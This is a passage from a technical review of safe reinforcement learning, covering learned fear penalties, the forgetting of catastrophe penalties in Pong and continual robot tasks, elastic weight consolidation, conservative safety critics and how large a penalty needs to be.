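If the agent keeps visiting the state, 9,000 more safe visits barely change the score, because the state still makes up 1% of the safe list. If the agent avoids the state, that share shrinks and the score rises without any new evidence of danger. Avoiding a state can therefore increase the fear of it, whereas in the plain DQN, avoiding a catastrophe makes its penalty fade.

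The safe list can also stop growing. In the pseudocode of the first version, states enter the lists only when an episode ends. An agent that has learned to stay on the hill indefinitely therefore adds no safe examples, and its fear model keeps training on old ones.

A designer could correct the score by dividing its odds by the ratio N_s/N_d. In the first row, odds of 10 to 1 divided by 1,000 become 1 to 100, which restores the true frequency of about 1%. The corrected penalty of 0.4 would still exceed 0.02, the amount that stepping right instead of left adds to the next reward on the hill. But the corrected score would also fall as safe visits accumulated, so the fear could fade again, though more slowly than in the DQN.

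Part of the inflation may be useful, because the true frequency comes from policies that mostly turned back in time, while the penalty is supposed to protect the agent if its policy changes. A state at 0.97 is dangerous for an agent that always moves right, even if a careful agent rarely falls from it. But the balanced score does not separate such a state from a harmless one that happened to precede a few catastrophes.

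Spillover can also occur within the fear model, as in the steps-to-cost model, and the DQN then learns the mistaken penalties like any other reward. This matters little on the hill, because positions numerically close to a danger state are also close to the edge.

### A guarantee for an imperfect fear model

The second theorem by Lipton and colleagues concerns errors in the fear model. It compares an agent that plans with a fear model learned from N examples to one that plans with the true fear model. If both use the same discount factor, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss is at most a constant times

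λ·[VC + log(1/δ)]/N.

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how many different labellings a type of classifier can produce. A more flexible classifier needs more examples. The theorem also covers an agent that plans with a smaller discount factor than the real one, adding a second term for the rewards the agent then neglects.

The loss shrinks as N grows, but slowly when the fear factor is large. The fear model for the hill has one input, 128 hidden units and one output, so it has 385 weights. If its VC dimension is also about 385, the expression falls below 1 only after about 15,000 examples, even without the constant.

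The assumptions are also stricter than the experimental conditions. The fear model must make the fewest possible errors on its examples, and a loss that shrinks as 1/N generally requires some classifier of the chosen type to always be right. But whether a state leads to a catastrophe within 20 steps depends on noise and on the agent's policy, so the same state can receive both labels.

The examples should also come from the states that the agent visits under its final policy, but they come from earlier policies. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues account for this by adding a term that grows with the fear factor and with how much the visited states change from one policy to the next. That term is small only if the policy changes slowly. The theorem does not account for the balanced batches, which change the relative frequency of danger and safe states far more than one policy update would.

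Even a perfect fear model would not remove the loss from the first theorem, because the second theorem compares two agents that both receive the fear penalty. Lipton and colleagues also note that the method may fail entirely in tasks where a single action could cause a catastrophe from any state. No state would then be safer than another, so a penalty on states could not steer the agent away from catastrophe.

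### Fear learned from examples

Later researchers replaced the agent's own catastrophes with examples from other sources. This would avoid the early failures that intrinsic fear requires, but it makes the method depend heavily on the quality of the examples. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained an intrinsic reward on people's pulse measurements, which reflect bodily reactions such as nervousness near a cliff edge or when driving fast around a bend.

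In *Fear based Intrinsic Reward as a Barrier Function for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Sanchez, Sahin and Heard (2024) gave a memory network a few images of situations to avoid. An agent then lost reward in proportion to how closely its current view resembled those images. The images came from an empty grid room, but the agent had to cope with lava or moving obstacles. In the room with moving obstacles, memory networks with 68% to 95% accuracy on their examples led the agent to avoid the obstacles, but a network with 100% accuracy had learned features too specific to transfer.

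One network with 100% accuracy still worked in a lava room, so high accuracy did not always prevent transfer. In a task where the lava changes position, even a network with 54% accuracy made the agent avoid the feared views. If the two classes had equally many examples, 54% is barely better than guessing, so many harmless views must have triggered the penalty. Sanchez and colleagues count this run as successful avoidance, although their description implies that the agent had not yet reached its goal.

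A follow-up paper, *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025), used sequences of three images so that the memory network could recognise an approach to danger as well as a dangerous view. The agent had to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal. Stepping into the street ended the episode but gave no penalty, so an agent without the memory network received no signal that the street was bad. The memory network learned from 38 short approaches to the street and 38 harmless movements. The agent lost reward whenever the network's score for its last few views exceeded a threshold.

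A low threshold makes the agent afraid of anything that vaguely resembles an approach. A high one restricts the fear to close matches. Sanchez and colleagues trained each agent with PPO for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps and averaged the results over five runs:

| Agent | Episode length | Fear penalty per episode | Average goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 ± 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 ± 19 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
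| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 ± 9 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 ± 11 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 ± 7 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

Sanchez and colleagues conclude that too low a threshold "traumatizes" the agent, which then survives longer but finds the goal less often. They compare this to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people may treat irrelevant features of a threat as signs of danger. In one run with the lowest threshold, the agent moved to a spot where nothing triggered the penalty.

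The averages support this conclusion only weakly. No agent learned the task, although an earlier method that starts from a known good policy had reached an average reward of 0.77. The longest episodes occurred at the middle threshold, not the lowest. At the highest threshold, the agent died slightly sooner than it did without fear.

The result for single images is clearer. The penalty applied almost constantly and averaged about half a point per step, so in two steps the agent lost about as much as it could gain by reaching the goal. Sanchez and colleagues explain that the agent was penalized just for staying alive, which made ending the episode its best choice. A uniform fear score would cause the same reversal on the hill. When fear spreads to every state, the agent can no longer use it to locate the danger, and if death ends the penalty, the agent has a reason to seek death.

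In both studies, the memory network learned its examples before the agent started training, so the fear could not fade, but safe experience could not correct it either.

### Adjustable fear in driving agents

A fixed fear factor has to suit the whole of training. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, warn that excessive fear makes a driving agent overly conservative, and let the weight of the fear adjust itself. Their method, SAGE, trains several models to predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation. It defines fear as

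fear = β·(predicted cost) + (1 − β)·(model uncertainty),

where β lies between 0 and 1. The weight on this fear rises while its average exceeds a set target and falls while it is below.

The adjustment corrects a weight that is too high or too low, but not errors in the fear estimates. If the models overestimate the danger of safe roads, average fear stays above the target and the weight keeps rising. Including uncertainty also raises the fear estimates for unfamiliar roads, even when they are safe.

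SAGE has another feature that may correct such errors. When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert controller takes over the driving, and the agent learns from the recorded steps. This gives the agent data about the situations it fears, data that the plain DQN on the island and the bean-eating network lacked. After Hu and colleagues switched the agent to a new route, its average fear and the number of takeovers rose, and the takeovers then declined as it learned.

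In traffic scenes based on Waymo recordings and altered to be more dangerous, SAGE completed 79.6% of unseen scenarios and collided in 13.2%. FNI-RL, an earlier driving method based on a learned fear signal, completed 63.8% and collided in 29.0%. An ordinary actor-critic agent completed 46.8% and collided in 43.8%. Their average speeds were 7.9, 8.1 and 8.4 metres per second, respectively, so fear did not make the cars stop. The comparison does not show how much the adjustable weight contributed, because only SAGE had an expert who could take over during training.

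Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, raise a different objection to FNI-RL, that its fear signal depends only on the current state. Two similar traffic scenes therefore produce similar fear, whatever the car does next and whatever the other drivers intend. They propose predicting how the scene will develop after an action and basing the fear on that prediction. The signal could then be high for accelerating beside a turning lorry without being high for every action there.

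Intrinsic fear partly avoids this problem because it scores the state that follows the action. But one step usually changes a scene very little, so braking and accelerating can lead to next states with almost the same score. Predicting several steps ahead separates the two actions more clearly, if the predictions are right. Safety critics likewise estimate the risk of taking an action in a given state, and use the estimate to restrict what the agent may do.

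## Pong and changing robot tasks: penalties that fade while learning continues

The plain DQN on the hill kept falling after it had learned to turn back, but the experiment could not rule out causes other than forgetting. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested for forgetting more directly in *Trial without Error* by switching off learning in an agent that played Pong.

### A penalty larger than any return

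In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Saunders and colleagues counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. The ordinary game gives no reason to avoid this zone, and agents without a penalty entered it more than ten thousand times. The agent learned with A3C, an actor-critic method that trains on the most recent steps without a replay buffer. At first, a person blocked every entry. After that, the agent could enter the zone but received a large negative reward each time.

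The penalty was 46 points larger than the best return of any agent that played without it, so no gain in the game could make up for an entry. Rewards in Pong were not clipped, so the network received the full penalty. Entries became rare, but their rate settled above zero.

### Switching off learning

The remaining entries could have two causes. A3C samples its actions from the network's probabilities, so even a well-trained agent occasionally picks an unlikely action. Continued training could also make the forbidden action more likely again. To separate these causes, Saunders and colleagues had the agent either sample its actions or always take the most probable one, and they either kept the learning rate at 0.0001 or set it to zero, which freezes the weights.

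They ran this test on an agent that received a penalty for each forbidden move while a program stopped the move from taking effect. The table therefore gives attempts per episode, with standard errors:

| Choice of action | Learning continues | Weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.012 ± 0.004 | 0.003 ± 0.001 |
| Most probable action | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0 |

Random choice does not seem to be the main cause of the attempts to enter the zone. The agent that always took the most probable action made more of them, about one in every 13 episodes, and stopped only when its weights no longer changed. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets the penalty and has to relearn it.

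They do not explain why the deterministic agent did worse while learning continued. One possibility is that a random agent tries the forbidden action as soon as its probability starts to rise, and the penalty lowers that probability again. A deterministic agent gets no penalty until the action has become the most probable one, and it may then repeat the action several times before the next update.

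After the ordinary agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking the forbidden action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues do not say whether they measured this on a fixed set of screens, so part of the range may come from differences between screens.

The test shows that continued weight updates caused most attempts, but not which kind of update, because a learning rate of zero stops them all. A3C's entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, which works against very small probabilities. But the bonus's direct push on an action shrinks roughly in proportion to the action's probability, so it is negligible at one in a billion. A rise from there to 0.3 more likely came through weights that the network shares between screens and actions. A tabular agent trained with the same bonus could test this.

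A frozen agent also keeps whatever policy it had when learning stopped. If its weights had been frozen while the forbidden action had a probability of 0.3, it would have kept trying to enter the zone indefinitely. Stopping training therefore preserves a safe policy only if the designer stops it while the policy is safe, and it also prevents the agent from adapting.

### When the task changes

In Pong, the task stayed the same, and the penalty disappeared from the data because the agent avoided the zone. When an agent moves to a new task, all the old data can disappear at once. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in sequence. PPO's success on earlier tasks fell sharply after each change of task. SAC, an actor-critic method with a replay buffer, kept its old skills as long as enough old samples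 remained in the buffer. The study measured successful parking, so it doesn't show whether safety constraints fade in the same way.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) also measured safety in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. A simulated robot arm learned to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then went through the three tasks again. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal. The cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lay on the table. The constraint was the same in all three tasks.

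Under CPO, the constrained method that left the robot hand motionless, costs rose abruptly when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets the constraint when the reward changes.

The second spike is the stronger evidence, because the agent had already learned to push the button without such high costs. But CPO had also lost some of its skill at the button task by then, and an arm that is relearning a movement may hit the mug even if its estimate of the danger is still correct. Comparing the cost critic's estimates for the same mug positions before and after the change would show whether that estimate had faded too.

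### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) slows down changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced it and applied it to Atari games, among other problems. When a task ends, the algorithm stores each weight's value θ*_i and an importance F_i. On the next task, it minimises

loss on the new task + (λ/2)·Σ F_i·(θ_i − θ*_i)²,

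where the sum runs over all weights and λ sets the strength of the protection. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight. For a policy π, the importance is

F_i = average of [∂ log π(a|s)/∂θ_i]²,

taken over states and actions from the old task. A weight is important if a small change to it would strongly alter the probabilities of the actions the agent took.

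The earlier example with edge cell E and path cell P shows how this can help. Suppose the agent has fully learned the penalty. The weights are (−100, 0), E is at −100, and P is at −80 through spillover. Without protection, training on P alone until its value is correct raises E to about −35. If each weight's importance is the squared gradient of E's value with respect to that weight, the first weight has importance 1 and the second has 0. With strong protection, only the second weight changes. It rises to 135, and both cells reach their correct values. But P now needs 23 visits to rise above 0, compared with 7 without protection.

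The protection depends on measuring the importance at E, but an agent that avoids E stops collecting samples there. Coursey and colleagues compute F from the last episode of each task, when a successful agent rarely visits the states where it learned the constraint. The method can still protect the actions that keep the agent away from danger, such as turning back before an edge, if the sample includes them.

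A second weakness of EWC is that it may barely protect the weights behind actions the agent firmly avoids. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows that EWC assigns almost no importance to the weights behind very confident classifications. The importance of an output's final weights contains the factor (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. If the same formula is applied to a policy like the one in Pong, a forbidden action with p = 10⁻⁹ that never occurs in the sample contributes a factor of 10⁻¹⁸. The more reliably the agent avoids an action, the less EWC would protect that action's weights. Liu and Chang derive their result for classification, and it does not carry over directly to robots with continuous movements.

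### What preserved the constraint

EWC alone preserves whatever the agent has learned, including unsafe behaviour. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) therefore added a penalty. Their method, Safe EWC, trains PPO with EWC and replaces the reward r with r − 5·cost. They tested it on two simulated running robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", which lost legs and regained them every million steps. Each step above a speed limit had a cost of 1.

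On the intact cheetah, the total cost per visit to the task was 787 for CPO, 25,044 for PPO with EWC and 680 for Safe EWC. When the agents returned to this task, their reward was lower than at the end of the previous visit, by 47% for CPO, 26% for PPO with EWC and 20% for Safe EWC. These percentages measure how much running skill the agents forgot, but not how much they forgot about safety.

The 2026 study repeated the comparison with more algorithms and added the mug. CPPO-PID is a version of PPO that continually adjusts the weight it gives to costs. The table shows averages over all tasks and five runs:

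| Method | Cheetah: cost | Cheetah: reward | Ant: cost | Ant: reward | Mug: cost | Mug: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 2,079 | 9,181 | 3,282 | 112,210 | 0.89 |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 2,037 | 11,062 | 3,645 | 130,253 | 0.88 |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 1,631 | 312 | 2,690 | 25,014 | 0.14 |
| CPO | 496 | 1,536 | 886 | 2,709 | 68,818 | 0.85 |
| CPPO-PID | 577 | 1,488 | 801 | 2,689 | 18,057 | 0.01 |

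Safe EWC also avoided the spikes that CPO showed at the change to the button task, but its total cost on that task was higher, at about 42,000 compared with 8,400 for CPO. Both figures varied widely between runs.

Adding EWC to PPO lowered the cost slightly for the cheetah and raised it for the ant and the arm. The cost fell sharply only when Coursey and colleagues added the penalty. They did not train PPO with the penalty alone, so we can't tell from their results how much EWC contributed to safety. CPPO-PID had similarly low costs without EWC, and Coursey and colleagues report that the other constrained methods did not forget safety as drastically as CPO did.

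The researchers also tried adding the cost to the network's training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The reported results were identical in every digit to those of PPO with EWC and no penalty. They suggest that the cost term was too weak relative to the other terms. A simpler explanation is that a recorded cost does not depend on the network's weights, so adding it to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged.

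In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) isolate the effect of EWC better. They trained a safe policy on one Frozen Lake layout, then continued training on a layout with different holes, with and without EWC. When they returned the agent to the first layout, it avoided all the holes in one of ten runs without EWC and in six of ten with it. All agents learned the new layout perfectly. In a second gridworld, which had poisoned apples, EWC made no difference to safety on the old task.

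Small losses of safe behavior were enough to make the old policy unsafe. Without EWC, the agent still chose a safe action in 88% of the cells next to a hole, but a single wrong choice on its path ended the episode. EWC raised the share to 94%, and SafeAdapt, the method Anisimov and colleagues propose, kept it at 100%. SafeAdapt calculates a range for each weight so that any policy with all its weights in range is certain to act safely in those cells. If a weight leaves its range, the method moves it back inside. This requires a complete list of unsafe actions and a small, finite world.

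### What the protection cost

Compared with PPO and EWC alone, Safe EWC earned 20% less reward on the cheetah and 26% less on the ant. Much of this loss was unavoidable, since faster running earns more reward and breaks the speed limit. CPO earned about as much as Safe EWC on both robots.

Safe EWC reduced task success much more on the arm. CPO completed 85% of its attempts and Safe EWC only 14%, with 3% on the faucet and none on the drawer. EWC is probably not the main reason, because PPO succeeded about equally often with and without it. The size of the penalty is a more likely reason. Coursey and colleagues had chosen the factor of 5 for the running robots, where the cost is at most 1 per step. They kept it for the mug, whose cost can reach 90, so a fallen mug subtracts 450 points at every step. An arm that stays away from the mug avoids this loss but cannot reach the goal behind the mug.

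### Would mistaken fears survive too?

EWC can't distinguish justified avoidance from mistaken avoidance. If an agent learned a needless detour on the first task, the importance values would protect the weights behind it just as they protect the weights that keep the agent away from a real danger. The example with P suggests that protection slows the correction of a false value even when the agent visits the state. If the agent doesn't visit the state, EWC doesn't supply the missing data.

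A variant by Coursey and colleagues shows that it is hard to protect only the right weights. It divides each sample's contribution to F by 1 plus the cost at that step, so behaviour that broke the constraint gets less protection. The change did not reliably reduce costs. It would not help against excessive fear either, because a needless detour has no cost and so keeps its full protection.

A penalty that was once justified can also become mistaken. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) points out that a policy may keep satisfying a constraint that no longer describes what is safe. He proposes updating the constraints as conditions change, which conflicts with holding the old weights in place.

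None of these studies tests whether EWC preserves mistakenly low value estimates for safe states. The closest evidence comes from the parking experiments, where agents that started with the difficult parallel-parking task did worse on later tasks. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers a bias left by the first task as one possible explanation, but those agents were trained without EWC. A direct test would take copies of an agent that wrongly avoids a safe area, send them through that area equally often with and without EWC, and compare how quickly their value estimates recover.

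## Conservative safety critics: overestimating risk on purpose

Elastic weight consolidation can only preserve caution that an agent already has. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately add caution by making the agent overestimate the risk of its actions, so that it fails less often while learning. Spillover causes the same kind of error by accident, and such errors can persist, as they did in the bean-eating network. The drawbacks of deliberate caution therefore depend on which actions' risks the agent overestimates and whether later experience can correct those estimates.

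### How a safety critic filters actions

A safety critic is a network that estimates Q_C(s, a), the probability of a future failure after action a in state s. It needs only a signal that is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise. Like a DQN, it learns by bootstrapping. The target is 1 if the step ends in failure and γ·Q_C(s′, a′) otherwise, where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action the current policy would take there. With γ = 0.99, an action that makes failure certain two steps later has a value of about 0.98.

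Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's estimate of the action's risk. If the estimate is at or below a threshold ε, the agent executes the action; otherwise it draws again. When the critic overestimates an action's risk and the estimate exceeds ε, the agent doesn't execute the action, so it gets no evidence to correct the estimate.

### The conservative term

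Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted their method from conservative Q-learning, which deliberately underestimates rewards when an agent learns from a fixed set of data. They reversed the sign to overestimate risk. The critic minimises

½·average of (Q_C − target)² − α·(average Q_C of the policy's actions − average Q_C of recorded actions).

The first part is the usual TD error. The second raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the replay buffer. The weight α sets the strength of this effect.

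For a table with fixed targets, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows how much the term changes each estimate:

change in estimated risk = α·(π/β − 1).

Here π is the probability that the policy chooses the action in that state, and β is the action's share of the recorded choices there. With α = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, the formula gives these results:

| Policy's share (π) | Recorded share (β) | Change in estimated risk |
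|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | +0.50 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | −0.25 |
| 20% | 2% | +4.50 |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the estimates at 1, so an action like the one in the last row would look certain to cause a failure. The change is never negative when averaged over the policy's own choices, so the critic overestimates the policy's overall risk, but it can still underestimate the risk of individual actions. For example, an action in the third row with a true risk of 0.20 would get an estimate of −0.05 and could pass the filter.

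The term responds to changes in the policy, not to danger. While the policy is changing, bootstrapping adds up the excess from future steps. An average excess of 0.01 per step would grow to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 over a long episode, enough to make every action look fatal. Once the policy's choices match the recorded ones, the extra caution disappears, and the remaining estimates could fade like any others.

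### Thresholds and resampling

The threshold changes during training according to

ε = (1 − γ)·(χ − recent failure rate),

where χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode. In the main experiments χ was 0.03 and γ was 0.99, so the threshold could never exceed 0.0003. If more than 3% of recent episodes failed, it became negative, and no valid probability could pass.

If the critic rated every action as too risky, a strict filter would stop the agent altogether. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen if the critic overestimates too much. In practice, their agent draws up to 100 actions and, if none passes, takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, so it keeps acting even when the critic exaggerates every risk. An error that raises the estimates for all actions in a state by the same amount doesn't change which is lowest, but an uneven error can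 steer the agent away from a useful action.

The critic also influences training, because the policy maximises reward minus a weighted estimate of risk, and the weight adjusts to the failure limit. When the critic overestimates an action's risk, the policy therefore becomes less likely to choose that action, even before the filter blocks it.

### What the guarantee requires

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each policy update, with high probability,

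failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2d)·γ·m/(1 − γ)².

ζ is the error from estimating the failure rate on a limited number of episodes, and Δ is the average overestimate of the new policy's risk relative to the old one's. The last term allows for the change in policy: d limits the size of the update, and m is the largest average change in risk that the new choice of actions causes in any state.

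A larger overestimate, Δ, lowers the bound, which is the formal argument for caution. But with the settings used in the experiments, γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400·m, and Δ would have to be 14 times m to cancel it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a worst-case value of 2 for m in their proof, which would require an overestimate of 28, but the critic's estimates cannot exceed 1. The guarantee could hold only if the policy's risk changed very little in every state, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from its experiments.

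The theory also leaves out the network's errors early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report quite a few failures even with χ set to 0. They attribute the failures mainly to these early errors, which they say they cannot account for precisely.

### Failures and returns in five tasks

The experiments used five simulated robot tasks. In two, a point-shaped agent and a car each had to cross an area with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, in one task without toppling it and in the other without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already stand. Episodes lasted 500 steps, and each result is an average over four random seeds.

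The conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. Its returns were similar to or better than those of all the other methods, including an agent with no safety constraint. CPO also reached almost no failures, but later in training, as did a safety critic that used an ensemble of 20 networks instead of the conservative term. Lowering χ reduced failures further but made reward grow more slowly.

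It is less clear how much of this came from deliberately overestimating risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance, although the formula for the tabular case predicts that the largest α changes the risk estimate a hundred times as much as the smallest. The cap, and selecting the lowest risk among many draws, may have hidden the difference. Testing a critic with α = 0 and the same filter would separate the benefit of filtering from the benefit of overestimating.

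### How the extra risk reaches safe actions

In a network, the conservative term also changes estimates for actions outside the batch. A training step with step size η changes the estimate for another state-action pair x by approximately

η·α·∇Q_C(x)·[∇Q_C(policy's action) − ∇Q_C(recorded action)].

The critic's estimated risk for x rises if the gradient of that estimate has a larger inner product with the gradient for the policy's action than with the gradient for the recorded action. This condition does not depend on the true risk of x.

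Suppose the conservative term has raised the estimated risk of a proposed action A from 0 to 0.5. A has features (1, 0), and another action B has features (0.8, 0.6), the same numbers as the edge and path cells. B is safe, but its estimated risk rises to 0.4, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 blocks it. Two safe trials of B at a step size of 0.5 would lower the estimate to 0.2 and then to 0.1, which is low enough to pass, but the agent can't make those trials while the filter blocks B.

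Filtering can then make the error worse. The policy still proposes B, but the buffer receives no new examples of it, so B's share of the records shrinks and the conservative term directly raises its estimated risk. If the policy proposes B 20% of the time and B makes up 2% of the records, the estimate rises to the cap. The fear model had a similar flaw, since avoiding a state could raise that state's score.

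Two things can break this loop. The policy may learn to propose B less often, which weakens the conservative term but also makes B less likely to be tried. Or B may have the lowest estimated risk of the 100 candidates, in which case the agent takes it despite the threshold and collects the missing data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not compare the critic's estimates with true risks, so we don't know how often their agents blocked safe actions.

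### The price of caution in other tests

Mani and colleagues got less favourable results with the conservative critic on two navigation tasks, PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in which the agent had to reach a goal or press buttons in order while avoiding hazards. Over two million steps, the conservative critic kept costs closer to the limit than CVPO, another constrained method, but performed the tasks worse. Adding the steps-to-cost predictions helped it learn faster.

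CVPO also updates its policy differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overestimation. Differences between the tasks may also explain part of the contrast with the original results. In PointGoal1, touching a hazard adds to a cost that is allowed to reach 10 per episode, so an agent can touch hazards sometimes and stay within the limit. A filter that treats every contact as a failure does not use this allowance.

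The main argument for caution is that networks can also underestimate risk. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, point out that a network can extend low risk estimates from safe states to nearby states from which failure is unavoidable. They first trained a safety policy in simulation, then let a second policy learn to reach goals. The safety policy took over when its critics estimated that returning to a safe region would take too many steps.

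On a version of Cart-Pole, taking over at an estimate of 30 steps prevented all mistakes in every run, but the agent reached few of its goals. With a limit of 70 steps, it reached more goals but made many more mistakes. The best compromise was to take over at 70 and return control only once the estimate had fallen below 30. The agent then reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent without protection, and made at most 27 mistakes in a training run.

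Part of this loss came from goals close to the end of the track, where even a small error is fatal. Caution there may be justified, so false alarms may not explain the whole drop in success rate. The best thresholds depended on the task. For a simulated drone, using the same limit for taking control and returning it was safer than using two different ones.

### SOOPER and its safe starting policy

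An agent that can hand control to a competent policy loses less when it overestimates risk. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, build on this with an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts with a prior policy that is safe but performs poorly, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. A new policy then learns to do better. Before the agent executes an action from the new policy, it checks whether

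cost so far + γ^t·(pessimistic future cost) < cost budget.

Here t is the number of steps since the episode began. The future cost is calculated as if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. If the total reaches the budget, the prior policy acts immediately.

SOOPER makes the estimate pessimistic by training several models of the environment and adding a cost wherever their predictions disagree. ORAC instead used disagreement to lower the estimated cost of unfamiliar routes. SOOPER's pessimism should shrink as new data bring the models into agreement, while the conservative term depends on how often the policy chooses an action compared with how often that action appears in the records.

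The new policy learns in simulated episodes generated by the models. An episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what the prior policy would still earn. This gives it a reason to find better routes that don't trigger the fallback. Uncertainty adds to the cost in the safety check, but planning also adds a reward bonus where the models disagree, which counteracts the agent's tendency to stay in familiar territory.

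Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER satisfies its safety constraint throughout learning with high probability. The proof assumes that the prior policy is safe under every model consistent with what the agent knew at the start. It also assumes smooth dynamics with known limits and uncertainty estimates that reliably contain the true values. The safe prior is the strongest assumption, because someone has to produce that policy before the agent starts. The method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues needs only a failure signal, but its agent has to fail to learn.

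SOOPER roughly doubled the return of its prior policy on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, and it met the safety constraint throughout training. The result is an average over five runs.

Wendl and colleagues also varied the amount of pessimism in a task where a cart swings up a pole. Performance was higher with less pessimism, which they describe as an inherent tradeoff with exploration, but the loss from stronger pessimism was not significant in this one task. On PointGoal2, SOOPER reached optimal performance from three priors with different degrees of caution, so the initial caution did not become permanent.

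The choice of fallback mattered more in another experiment, where the agent had to find a goal half the usual size. A fallback that braked kept the agent within its cost limit, but the agent learned more slowly than with a prior trained to reach the larger goal. Braking gives the agent little experience that could help it find the goal.

### Calibration and false alarms

Researchers have since tried to make risk estimates more accurate. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues that a critic can cause needless caution when its outputs do not match the true probability of staying safe, and proposes a critic that tracks this probability over long periods. *AnySafe* (2025) calibrates the threshold that defines which situations count as failures. The calibration does not cover the value function learned from that definition, so an error in that function could still block safe actions.

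Some designers accept more false alarms to catch more failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares its critic with SafeFall, an existing failure predictor. In tests with disturbances on flat terrain, the critic missed 8.0% of unsafe episodes, compared with 16.8% for SafeFall. The critic also raised more false alarms, a tradeoff the paper defends as the right choice in high-risk settings.

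When failures are rare, a critic with even a modest false-alarm rate blocks many safe actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are unsafe, and the critic misses 8% of the unsafe ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the safe ones. It blocks about 9 unsafe actions and 99 safe ones. This may be worthwhile if a failure would destroy the robot and other safe actions lead to the same goal, but not if the blocked actions include the only route to that goal.

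*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) measures both false alarms and missed hazards for its own hazard critic, and finds that the critic classifies a non-negligible share of unsafe actions as safe. It counts a false alarm when the agent takes an action that the critic had judged unsafe and the step turns out to be safe. This method probably undercounts false alarms for any critic that helps choose actions, because safe actions that the agent always rejects never enter the data.

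## A lava gridworld: how large the penalty needs to be

Making the penalty smaller is simpler than the methods described so far, which add a network, a memory or a filter to the agent. To first order, the side effects of an update are proportional to its error, so a penalty twenty times larger than necessary lowers the values of safe states about twenty times as much.

In the example with edge cell E and path cell P, P should be worth +1 and standing still is worth 0. The table shows the effect of one update at E for penalties of different sizes, and how much of the penalty remains after training on P alone until P's value is correct.

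| Penalty at E | P after one update at E | Visits until P is above 0 | E once P is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.4 | 1 | +0.62 |
| −5 | −2 | 2 | −0.1 |
| −100 | −40 | 6 | −17.2 |
| −1,000 | −400 | 9 | −179 |

P recovers after two visits with a penalty of −5, compared with six for −100. Each visit halves the error at P, so doubling the penalty adds only about one visit. However, the last column shows that after a penalty of −5, training on P brings E almost back to 0, and after −1, it makes the edge look better than standing still. More updates at E would preserve more of the penalty, but a larger penalty can always fade further before the edge looks safe.

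### The smallest sufficient penalty

How large the penalty needs to be depends on the task. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the other rewards are. A policy counts as safe if no other policy has a lower probability of reaching an unsafe state, so a safe policy may still reach one sometimes.

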